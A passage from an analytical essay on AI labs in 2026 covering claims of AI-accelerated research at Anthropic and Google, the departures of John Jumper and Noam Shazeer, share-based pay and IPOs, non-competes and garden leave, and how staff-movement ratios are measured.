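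The result depends heavily on the equal weights. Tripling the rate of discovery would take only about five times the labour if labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, but almost 39 times if it were 0.3. The staff's figure somewhat supports Cotra's choice, but people's impressions of their own speed are weak evidence.

Faster coding alone probably could not produce a tenfold gain, for a reason readers discussed under an essay by Thomas Kwa, also of METR. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the day's work takes 55% of the time it used to, making the researcher 1.8 times as productive. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's productivity. One reader's team could test product ideas more quickly and cheaply than before, but found good ones about as often. For Cotra's figure to be right, Claude must also be helping people choose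 experiments and interpret the results, or doing much of that work itself.

### Google's different answer

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. An internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

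The 88% includes any change that a person steered, even if they did little of the work. If a programmer spends five minutes correcting an agent on a job that would once have taken five hours, that change counts. The steady index is stronger evidence against a speed-up because it measures what all that code achieved.

In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu had become head of the lab in August, when Demis Hassabis stepped aside. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

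Both statements could be accurate. Progress may get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. If Google's people alone would now manage 70% of the old pace and AI supplies the other 30%, the index will keep rising steadily even though AI contributes a lot. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to compare with October's, and the head of a lab has an obvious reason to say that its methods are working. The October figures are the better evidence, though they come from Google and no outsider checked them the way METR checked Anthropic's.

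Anthropic may get more out of AI in research than Google does. Its models are particularly strong at long coding tasks, and Southern recalls that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that his company was "a bit behind" in that area. The two companies also use different indexes, which may account for some of the gap between their results.

### Why labs pay for researchers while automating research

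Labs are trying to automate the work of the people they pay the most. One explanation for the high pay is that AI can so far do only part of the job, and cheaper experiments can make the rest more valuable.

Suppose a lab tests 1,000 ideas a year and each success saves it $1 million. A researcher whose judgement raises the success rate from 3% to 5% adds 20 successes, worth $20 million. If agents let the lab test 10,000 ideas, the same judgement is worth $200 million. This holds only if the lab has enough chips for all those tests, good ideas don't run out and agents can't yet choose ideas as well as the researcher.

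METR's tests in November suggest that agents still lacked such judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, where a computer can check the answer. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best models succeeded about half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

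The models did much worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt immediately, but a lab may not know for months whether a new research direction was a good choice.

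Designing a useful evaluation is close to part of Karpathy's job, since someone has to decide what his loop should measure. The test therefore supports paying for people with good judgement at the end of 2026, but it is weaker evidence about how long they will be worth the money. If the length of checkable tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold in a year, to about seven working weeks. Models may improve more slowly at tasks without clear answers, but Kinniment and colleagues found progress there too.

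### What Jumper did at Google

Jumper's best-known work, AlphaFold, also relied on a measure that was hard to game. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold learned from known structures and amino acid sequences to predict it in minutes or hours.

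In 2020 AlphaFold's second version dominated CASP, a competition in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet released, so contestants cannot train on the answers. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reports that AlphaFold has made more than 200 million predictions. The third version, in 2024, also covered how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and possible drugs.

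Jumper trained as a theoretical chemist and took charge of the AlphaFold team six months after finishing his PhD. In his farewell post, he said Hassabis took "a real chance" on him by giving him the role. By June 2026 he was a vice president and engineering fellow at Google DeepMind, according to *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026).

Jumper had reportedly moved on to Google's AI coding effort by then. Bloomberg reported that DeepMind's employees and executives worried about the lack of a clear coding product for businesses, a market in which Anthropic and OpenAI were doing well. If Jumper did spend his last months at Google on coding, the company lost someone working on one of its main commercial weaknesses to a rival that was benefiting from it.

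### The end of the AlphaFold team

The Financial Times reported in the summer that Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Some members left Google, while others moved to different projects there or to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company DeepMind launched to build on the research. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, which suggests that Jumper's departure did not cause them. Google kept AlphaFold's public database and prediction server running.

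John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland who co-founded CASP, was not surprised. He thought DeepMind had chosen protein structure because it offered a clear test of whether the company had succeeded. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group developed some of the methods that AlphaFold built on, said she would have done the same.

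Moult also doubted that the break-up would slow other scientists down. DeepMind had released the code for running AlphaFold 3 and let academic researchers use the trained model, and independent groups had since developed their own versions. Researchers are therefore unlikely to lose the existing tools, but the break-up could still slow work on the problems that AlphaFold left unsolved. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. Other groups can work on these problems, but few have Google's computing power.

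Money may also have influenced the decision. Hassabis had made AlphaFold widely available for free, which reportedly caused friction inside Google because the project brought prestige but little direct revenue.

### Anthropic's science programme and Jumper's future job

Anthropic is trying to earn money from biology by selling Claude to scientists. In October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, which connects the model to tools laboratories already use, such as the research platform Benchling and the PubMed database of medical papers. In February 2026 it announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large American research organisations. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads its healthcare and life sciences division, wants "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude.

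In April Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology startup with fewer than ten employees, for $400 million in stock. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reports that most of the employees had done computational biology at the drug company Genentech. Anthropic paid more than $40 million per employee, as much as Meta had reportedly offered some AI researchers. Anthropic had already scheduled a June 30 event on AI for science when Jumper announced his move.

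This makes a biology job for Jumper plausible, and he would bring the programme credibility with scientists. But his record would suit other work too. Anthropic also reportedly recruited his AlphaFold co-authors, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, from the Gemini team, which suggests it wanted more than protein specialists. All three have trained large models and used them to solve a scientific problem, experience Anthropic could use in biology, coding or general research. They may not work together again, despite their shared history at AlphaFold.

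Anthropic and Google DeepMind confirmed Jumper's move in June. Neither Jumper nor Anthropic disclosed his title, team or start date at the time. He said he would take some time to recharge first, and garden leave may have delayed him further. It is unclear whether he has started. Adler and Pritzel's duties at Anthropic are also unclear.

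## Why researchers leave, and what holds them

By June 23 neither Noam Shazeer nor John Jumper had publicly explained why he was leaving Google. Six weeks later Axios mentioned both men in an article on the labs' trouble keeping researchers, but gave only general motives and quoted neither. Any explanation therefore rests on indirect evidence, mainly what their new employers could offer and what people disliked about working at Google.

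### Why private shares can be worth more, or less

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and could pay recruits in shares. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could match the dollar value of an offer, but its shares were already priced on the stock market every trading day. A private company's share price usually changes only when it raises money or arranges a sale. If the business grows quickly in between, a recruit may get shares at the old price shortly before public investors pay a higher one. Private shares also tend to trade at a discount because they are hard to sell, and a listing removes most of that discount.

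The two labs also had more room to grow than Alphabet, which was worth more than $4 trillion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion after a funding round in late May, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's at $852 billion. Either company could triple in value and still be worth less than Alphabet.

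But employees may also get less for private shares than they expected, or have to wait longer to sell them. Public investors may refuse to pay the last private price, which private investors usually paid for preferred shares with protections that employees don't get. The company may postpone its listing. Even after it lists, a lock-up agreement may bar employees from selling for a set time, often about six months, while the price falls. In the United States, an employee also generally owes income tax on a share award at its value on the day she receives the shares, even if they are worth less by the time she can sell them.

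Dilution is another cost. When a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. Selling new shares at a fair price need not hurt existing owners, because the company gets cash in return. Shares for staff bring in no cash, although they may attract people who make the company more valuable. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that OpenAI's stock-based pay had already grown more than fivefold in one year by the time the company signalled further raises in response to Meta's 2025 hiring spree.

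### Two grants of $20 million

Suppose one researcher accepts $20 million in Alphabet shares and another accepts $20 million in a private lab's shares. Alphabet keeps its share count level, while the lab increases its own by 10% by giving new shares to other employees. If the lab's total value rises by 50%, the lab grant is worth $20 million × 1.5 / 1.1, or about $27.3 million.

The last column of the table covers the case where the lab then goes public and its share price drops 20% before the lock-up ends. The owner of the Alphabet shares can avoid such a drop by selling them as soon as they vest.

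| Change in the company's value | Alphabet grant | Lab grant after dilution | Lab grant after a 20% drop during the lock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 50% | $10 million | $9.1 million | $7.3 million |
| No change | $20 million | $18.2 million | $14.5 million |
| Rises 50% | $30 million | $27.3 million | $21.8 million |
| Triples | $60 million | $54.5 million | $43.6 million |

If the lab and Alphabet change in value by the same percentage, the lab grant is worth less than the Alphabet grant, so it is the better choice only for someone who expects the lab to grow faster. If Alphabet's value stays level while the lab's either triples or halves, the lab grant has the higher average value when the chance of tripling is above 24%, or above 35% with the 20% drop during the lock-up.

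These are averages, and each researcher gets only one outcome. Someone with a mortgage and no savings may sensibly prefer the Alphabet shares even if the bet had better odds, while someone already rich can afford to lose it.

### What became of the two listings

Anthropic went public first, pricing its shares at $83, and they began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). The offering and a private sale to seven technology companies at the same price brought Anthropic about $117.6 billion before fees.

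The share price has moved a great deal since then. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) gives an opening price of $111.50 and a close of $88.30 on November 20. Four days later the shares fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). That low, reached within a week, was 32% below the opening price, a bigger drop than the example assumes. The shares then recovered to close at $91.88 on December 4 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

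At $91.88 each, Anthropic's 13.4 billion outstanding shares are worth about $1.2 trillion, 27% more than the company's value in May. Without the new money from the offering, the increase is about 15%. Staff who received shares at the May price may have gained more than 15%, because private valuations often include shares that a company has promised but not yet issued. Different ways of counting may also explain why Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relaying the Financial Times, gives Anthropic's value at the offering as $1.5 trillion, while the outstanding shares alone were worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each.

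Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in shares and share awards when trading began (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, although early employees probably hold far more than recent recruits. They could sell only a small part of it at once. MarketWatch found that non-founder directors, officers, and current and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $28 billion at the next day's close. More blocks become available between December 15 and February 2, a larger one follows the annual results, and the releases continue through the following year.

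The Information reported in *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* that Anthropic was considering unusually long lock-ups while letting some shareholders sell in the offering itself. In the end, existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares on offer.

The lock-up matters less to the summer's recruits than to long-serving staff. If Andrej Karpathy's shares first vest a year after he joined, he can't sell any before May 2027, and much of the lock-up will have expired by then. The share price in 2027 and later matters more to him than how the shares trade on the first day.

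OpenAI is still private. On June 29, less than two weeks after Shazeer announced he was joining, Dina reported that the company might delay its IPO until 2027 because Sam Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). By September, investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, and the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*).

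OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI had lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By then it had secured about $11 billion, Faisal reports.

If OpenAI completes the round on those terms, $20 million in shares priced at the company's June valuation would be worth about $29 million before dilution. A recruit's gain would be on paper, however. Unless OpenAI arranged a private sale, he could not sell until the company listed, and probably not until a lock-up after the listing ended. Shazeer's terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this applies to him.

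### Does money explain the moves?

Kahn doubts that money explains either move, since the Character.AI deal had already made Shazeer rich and Google paid both men extremely well. But he acknowledges that the two public offerings could bring wealth well beyond ordinary riches.

The argument from wealth is stronger for Shazeer than for Jumper. Economists often assume that extra money matters in proportion to what a person already has, and measure the benefit as:

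benefit = ln(wealth after / wealth before)

If benefit is measured by the logarithm of wealth, an extra $200 million gives someone with $500 million a benefit of 0.34 and someone with $20 million a benefit of 2.4, about seven times as much. Jumper's wealth is not public, but he never sold a startup to Google. The case that money didn't motivate him therefore depends on Kahn's impression of his character from interviews, and people seldom tell journalists that they are changing jobs for money. Kahn also says he doesn't know Shazeer.

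Some people who are already rich still want more money. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to wealthy technology workers, told Axios that engineers with a great deal of stock often worry that their good fortune will end. Some researchers also fear that AI will soon automate enough of their work to weaken their bargaining position, which gives them a reason to take the best offer now, even if they already have more than they can spend.

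Axios, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new recruits are coming for the money instead of the mission. The report is still useful evidence because Anthropic benefits from the idea that people join it for better reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company was offering base salaries of more than $400,000. Shares could easily matter more to an ordinary recruit on such a salary than they do to Shazeer.

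But people have turned down enormous sums, as Andrew Tulloch did before he eventually joined Meta. Google could also have matched most of the cash and shares its researchers were likely to be offered. So pay can explain a move from Google only if the recruit wanted the chance of a large gain from a stock market listing, which Google couldn't offer, or if Google chose not to match the offer.

Anthropic's listing offers a test of Kahn's view. People who join now receive shares at about the market price, as they would at Google. If the prospect of a listing drew many of the summer's recruits, Anthropic should find it harder to hire senior people from Google in 2027, while OpenAI can still offer that prospect until it lists. Other things will change too, but a sharp fall in such hires after November 2026 would count against Kahn's view. Anthropic's shares have traded for only two weeks, so it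 is too early to tell.

For now, Kahn is probably right that pay alone doesn't explain why Shazeer left, though the evidence is weaker for Jumper. Money may still have made it easier for either man to choose work he already preferred.

### Computing power, prospects and leaders

Researchers told Axios that they care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Computing power poorly explains the moves to Anthropic, which was short of chips in May. Google's researchers share its chips with search, advertising and Gemini's users, but no public figures show that Jumper, Jonas Adler or Alexander Pritzel could expect more computing power at Anthropic.

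A lab's prospects explain their choice better. According to Kahn, Anthropic released two significant updates to Claude Opus and the new Mythos class of models between February and June, while Google went about four months without widely releasing a frontier model. A researcher at the faster lab sees the results of his ideas sooner and gets more chances to correct mistakes. However, Anthropic's two best models were still offline when Jumper announced his move. If he chose Anthropic for its prospects, he must have expected the export controls to be temporary or thought the company would do well despite them.

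Jumper may also have wanted to do more science. Kahn writes that Jumper was interested in using large language models as scientific tools, and that science seemed to have become less of a priority at Google DeepMind after ChatGPT. The lab still has a large science team and has built a Gemini-powered "AI scientist" meant to assist researchers. But Jumper had reportedly moved to coding, while Amodei was saying publicly that Anthropic would do more in biology. This is the best evidence for Kahn's explanation, though it would be stronger if Anthropic had announced a biology job for Jumper.

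Trust in a lab's leaders is harder to assess. Axios reports that top researchers ask whether those leaders will use their power responsibly and in line with the researchers' own beliefs. Anthropic tells its staff that "the mission is what we're all here for", and it has made safety central to its public identity. But other companies also appeal to a sense of mission. In *‘Missionaries vs Mercenaries’* (2026), Michael Parekh recalls that Altman told OpenAI's researchers during Meta's raid that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Since several rivals make this appeal, it can't explain why someone chooses one of them over another. Shazeer and Jumper left the same company within days of each other and chose different labs, so they either judged the leaders differently or gave more weight to something else.

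Former colleagues can make a move less risky. A researcher who has already changed labs can tell friends whether the new managers keep their promises and how long it takes to get an experiment approved. Karpathy's new manager, for example, was Nick Joseph, a former OpenAI researcher. Adler and Pritzel could not have learned much this way from Jumper, who announced his move only days before the news of theirs.

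### Bureaucracy and caution at Google DeepMind

Current and former employees routinely described Google DeepMind to Kahn as bureaucratic and very risk-averse. He sums up the worst accounts as "bordering on sclerotic". The anonymous memo that people attribute to Shazeer made much the same complaints, so if he wrote it, Google had known for years what would drive him away.

Alphabet's defenders reply that a company with billions of users can't take the same chances as OpenAI or Anthropic. It has a duty to its shareholders not to gamble away its profits. A small company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice may lose some customers, but the same mistake in Google Search could reach much of the world within hours.

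That is a good defence of careful product launches, but it doesn't justify slow decisions about research. Internal experiments put no users at risk, and neither does moving chips quickly between teams. Kahn doesn't separate these kinds of delay, so it is unclear how much of the staff's frustration comes from caution that Google needs. His sources are also unnamed, and he was writing just after two famous researchers quit, when unhappy employees had more reason to talk.

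Kahn suggests that some of Google's leaders may not think they need to be bold. If Gemini roughly matches its rivals, the company can rely on Search, Android and its other products to bring the model to users. This plan may be sensible for shareholders, but it appeals less to a researcher who wants to build the best model and who may get little credit when Google succeeds because of its reach.

### Shares that have not vested

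Unvested shares are the most common way to keep employees, and they work best when the share price is rising. Nvidia is the clearest example. Parekh puts its staff turnover at 2.5% in the 2025 financial year, compared with an average of about 16% in the semiconductor industry. He credits its culture, but also notes that its shares rose 3,776% between 2019 and August 2024. Unvested shares worth $100,000 in 2019 would have been worth almost $3.9 million by then, which gave many employees a strong financial reason to stay whatever they thought of the culture.

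Google's faster-vesting grants leave researchers with less to lose by quitting. Suppose a researcher receives $40 million in shares that vest in equal quarterly parts. On a four-year schedule, she has $15 million after 18 months and would lose $25 million by leaving. On a two-year schedule, she already has $30 million and would lose only $10 million. A rival trying to hire her would therefore have $15 million less to replace.

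The faster schedule is effectively a raise, because it pays $20 million a year instead of $10 million. It helps Google compete with a rival's offer now, but a year later the researcher has less money to lose by leaving, unless Google gives her another grant. Kahn thinks Shazeer and Jumper probably received such grants. If they did, the grants may have kept them at Google during Meta's hiring spree and then made it cheaper for them to leave in 2026.

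### Garden leave in Britain and free movement in California

Google DeepMind is based in London, where British law lets an employer temporarily keep a departing researcher from joining a rival. A senior employee's contract may require six or twelve months' notice. During that time the employer can put him on garden leave, paying his salary while keeping him away from the office and its systems. He remains an employee, so he can't start another job without the employer's consent.

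A non-compete clause takes effect after employment ends. British courts enforce one only if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential research. Contracts often subtract any time on garden leave from the non-compete period, because a court may find the combined restriction too long. Contracts may also bar former employees from recruiting their old colleagues for some months.

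In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some British staff, and that six months was common among those working on Gemini. Google said it used them selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, urged researchers not to sign them.

If Google released a frontier model every four months, it could release three while a researcher waited out a year-long restriction. Much of his confidential knowledge would lose its value in that time, which is the purpose of the restriction, but he would also lose practice. His new employer would have to wait a year for someone it had hired partly for his up-to-date experience.

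Press reports conflict on when Jumper can start at Anthropic. According to one, he has a year of garden leave, which would keep him from starting until about June 2027. According to another, he stays at Google until the end of 2026. The reports may differ partly because "stays" could include garden leave, during which he would still be a Google employee. Six months of leave from mid-June would end in late December. That would fit the period Business Insider found to be common for Gemini staff, but it is a guess, because neither company gave a start date in June. If either report is right, he had not begun work at Anthropic by early December.

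California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has by contrast treated almost every non-compete clause as void since 1872, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 it has also barred employers from trying to enforce such clauses against workers in California, even if they signed the contract elsewhere. An employer there can offer to pay someone through a long notice period, but generally can't stop them from resigning and joining a competitor the next day.

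A Gemini researcher in Mountain View could therefore be at OpenAI within a week, while a colleague with the same job in London might have to wait six months. Moving to California may not free the Londoner, since Google could ask a British court to enforce a contract made in Britain. Shazeer had spent most of his career in California, which probably made his departure simpler than Jumper's.

### Trade secrets

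California protects trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. An employer can sue a person who takes such information and a company that uses it. But California's courts won't stop someone from joining a rival simply because he would inevitably use what he knows. The employer needs evidence that he took, disclosed or threatened to misuse particular secrets.

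Google has used this law before. Its self-driving car company, Waymo, sued Uber in 2017 after the engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files, left Google and then joined Uber when it bought his startup. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence. The downloads gave Waymo evidence it wouldn't have had if he had taken only what he remembered.

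In a newer dispute over recruitment, Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that the company used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates, according to Axios. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Hiring on that scale involves many conversations that could put a secret at risk, but it doesn't support the allegation, because people may change jobs freely.

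If Apple wins, labs may have to control interviews more closely. A recruiter can ask a candidate how she would design an efficient model, but asking about a project's codename invites her to describe what her employer is building. Tighter control would make hiring more awkward but wouldn't stop it. Trade-secret law mainly discourages people from taking files or talking carelessly, and it would not have kept Shazeer at Google if he wanted to work elsewhere.

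### What Google has changed since June

Companies rarely disclose what they pay individuals to stay, so outsiders can judge Google's response mostly by changes in its leadership and research. August's change of leadership at Google DeepMind and the reported move of some teams into the rest of Google could address the complaints about bureaucracy if researchers now have fewer managers to persuade. The move could also make the problem worse, since it would put those teams inside the larger company whose caution frustrated people.

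Hiring Barret Zoph that month added a senior researcher but didn't remove any of the reasons others had given for being unhappy. The Gemini 4 models Google released in the autumn may do more to keep people, because researchers who worry that their lab is falling behind have less reason to leave when its models improve. Google would have wanted better models anyway, so the release doesn't prove it had a retention plan.

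Google has a financial interest in the success of some of the people who left. It was one of the seven companies that bought shares privately alongside Anthropic's public offering in November. If Jumper, Adler and Pritzel help make Anthropic more valuable, Google will recover a little of what it lost when they resigned.

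## Counting who gained and who lost

The moves that made headlines in 2026 involved perhaps a dozen researchers, while the largest labs employ thousands of people. Google could lose a few famous scientists and still be hiring well, as Demis Hassabis argued in the week after Noam Shazeer and John Jumper announced they were leaving. Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*, quotes him saying that Google has "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" and wins its "fair share" of the best people.

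### What the best count found

Zeki Data, a British data company, produced the most detailed figures and shared them with Fortune. Nolan (2026) published them on August 27 in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki tracked 20,900 people at 10 companies, using public information it compiled in August. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff. It left out managers, executives, interns, and people in customer-facing or non-technical jobs. The total may be too low because some employees leave no public trace.

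| Lab | Period | People who joined for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |

Hassabis was right that Google DeepMind was still gaining staff, but its advantage had shrunk a great deal in three years. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the 12 months before the count, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and the other 40% elsewhere.

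These figures are good evidence that the June moves were part of a wider trend, because they probably don't include the most famous people who moved. Shazeer and Jumper were both vice presidents, so Zeki's rule against counting executives should have excluded them. The less senior researchers in the data were also choosing Anthropic more than any other lab.

In 2025, OpenAI hired nearly six people for each one it lost, about twice Meta's rate, although headlines that year suggested that Meta was winning at OpenAI's expense. Almost as many of the people who left DeepMind went to Meta as to Anthropic, though few of the moves to Meta made the news.

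The table compares the labs over different periods. DeepMind's latest figure covers a quarter that still had a month to run, while its rivals' figures cover all of 2025. Nolan gives no 2025 ratio for DeepMind and no 2026 ratios for the others, so the gap between 2 and 22 may overstate or understate the real difference.

Fast growth also raises the ratio, even if a lab is no better at keeping people. If g is a lab's growth over a year and d is the number of people who left, both as a share of the staff it started with, then:

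joined / left = 1 + g / d

If two labs each lose 10% of their staff, but one grows by 20% and the other by 150%, their ratios of hires to departures will be 3 and 16. According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If Anthropic and OpenAI grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7% of the staff it started the year with and OpenAI about 21%. Faster growth therefore makes Anthropic's lead look bigger than it is, but Anthropic also seems to have kept a larger share of its staff.

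Some of Zeki's other findings sound worse for Google than they are. DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. But DeepMind could have hired the same number of people in both periods if total hiring had grown to about 2.6 times its earlier level. Nolan also reports a "net loss" in language models and multimodal systems, because 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of its joiners. But if 200 people had joined and 100 had left, DeepMind would have gained about 31 of these specialists and lost 19, a net gain of about 12.

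The loss of experience is harder to dismiss. Thirteen of the 29 authors Zeki counted on the AlphaFold 2 paper have left DeepMind, and new recruits can't replace what those 13 learned by building the system. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that DeepMind's decline coincided with tighter rules on publishing research, including a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. Such rules would put off academics, but OpenAI and Anthropic were growing quickly over the same period, so it's impossible to tell from the timing how much the rules mattered.

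### Where "11 to 1" came from

In June 2026, The Next Web wrote in its article on Jumper that engineers had been leaving DeepMind for Anthropic "at a ratio of nearly 11 to 1", attributing the figure to "industry analyses". It comes from *The SignalFire State of Tech Talent Report*, which the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) had published more than a year earlier, on May 20, 2025.

SignalFire based its report on public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. According to its method note, it compared staff retention at the labs over 2023 and 2024, and the ratio probably covers the same two years. SignalFire did not say how many engineers moved in either direction. It said some of the imbalance was to be expected, because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" while DeepMind had a larger team of long-serving staff.

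SignalFire also found that DeepMind still employed 78% of its recruits at the end of their second year, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The gap between DeepMind and Anthropic is much smaller than a reader would expect from the 11-to-1 figure alone.

Other publications repeated the numbers less accurately. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described the 80% as the retention rate for people hired "over the last two years", which would include people hired only a week earlier. In August 2026, IT168's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026) dated SignalFire's other figure, an 8-to-1 ratio for moves between OpenAI and Anthropic, to February 2026. SignalFire published a new talent report that summer, four days after Shazeer's announcement became widely known. But the report (SignalFire, 2026) used its data on six frontier labs to study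 how they are organised, and did not update either ratio.

More people probably still move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way, since Anthropic was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind in Zeki's data. But the 11 to 1 ratio is out of date. Anthropic has grown several times over since 2024, so many more of its employees could now move to DeepMind, which would lower the ratio. Zeki's figures don't include moves from Anthropic to DeepMind, and Anthropic lost so few people in 2025 that the ratio could even be higher now.

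### How 11 to 1 can shrink to less than 2 to 1

SignalFire wrote that engineers were eight times "more likely" to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. That sounds like a comparison of each employee's chance of moving. If the labs differ in size, comparing the number of people who moved each way gives a different ratio.

Suppose 22 people leave a lab of 6,000 for a lab of 1,000, and 2 people go the other way. The small lab is growing fast and fills 1,200 vacancies that year, while the large one fills 600.

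| Measure | Large lab to small | Small lab to large | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who moved | 22 | 2 | 11 to 1 |
| Moves per 1,000 employees | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Moves per 1,000 employees, for every 100 vacancies at the new lab | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.9 to 1 |

An employee of the large lab is 1.8 times as likely to move, not 11 times. She also has twice as many vacancies to apply for, which is enough to explain the remaining difference.

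The best measure depends on the question. A manager with 20 positions to fill cares about the number of people who moved. The rate per employee is better for judging how unsettled a workforce is. Adjusting for vacancies helps show which employer people prefer, but it can hide a real advantage, since a lab that can afford 1,200 new researchers is doing well.

Such a ratio can also change a lot when its smaller number changes by one. If one more person had left the small lab, the ratio would have dropped from 11 to about 7, and if one fewer had left, it would have doubled to 22. Without SignalFire's counts, nobody can tell whether its ratio is this sensitive.

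### Who the counts miss

People often update their profiles weeks or months after they change jobs, and some never do. Garden leave makes the delay longer. If Jumper has a full year of it, a count based on profiles might still place him at Google in spring 2027. London staff are more likely than Californians to have garden leave in their contracts, so recent figures may understate DeepMind's losses in particular.

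Counts also give everyone equal weight. A lab that loses the person who runs its pretraining and hires ten recent graduates has a ratio of 10 to 1. Zeki partly avoids this problem by leaving out interns and support staff, but it also leaves out the leaders whose exits could do the most harm.

The result can change completely depending on which jobs are counted. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them. For Meta, this is close to Zeki's figure, and Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) gives the exact result as two arrivals for each departure. For Anthropic, it is far below Zeki's figure of 22. SignalFire counted engineers of all kinds over a slightly different period, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. By the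 formula above, a lab that grows 152% a year with a ratio of 3 must lose 76% of its starting staff every year. That is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's finding that 80% of Anthropic's recruits stayed for two years, so Zeki's figure is more believable.

Many recruits don't come from a frontier lab. *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, an analysis of workforce data, found that nearly half of OpenAI's hires over three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft, and about a quarter came from Google alone. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) lists among Anthropic's recent recruits Eric Boyd, who led Microsoft's AI platform, and Jelani Nelson, who headed computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. A tally of moves between frontier labs omits both men, along with Andrej Karpathy, who came from his own startup.

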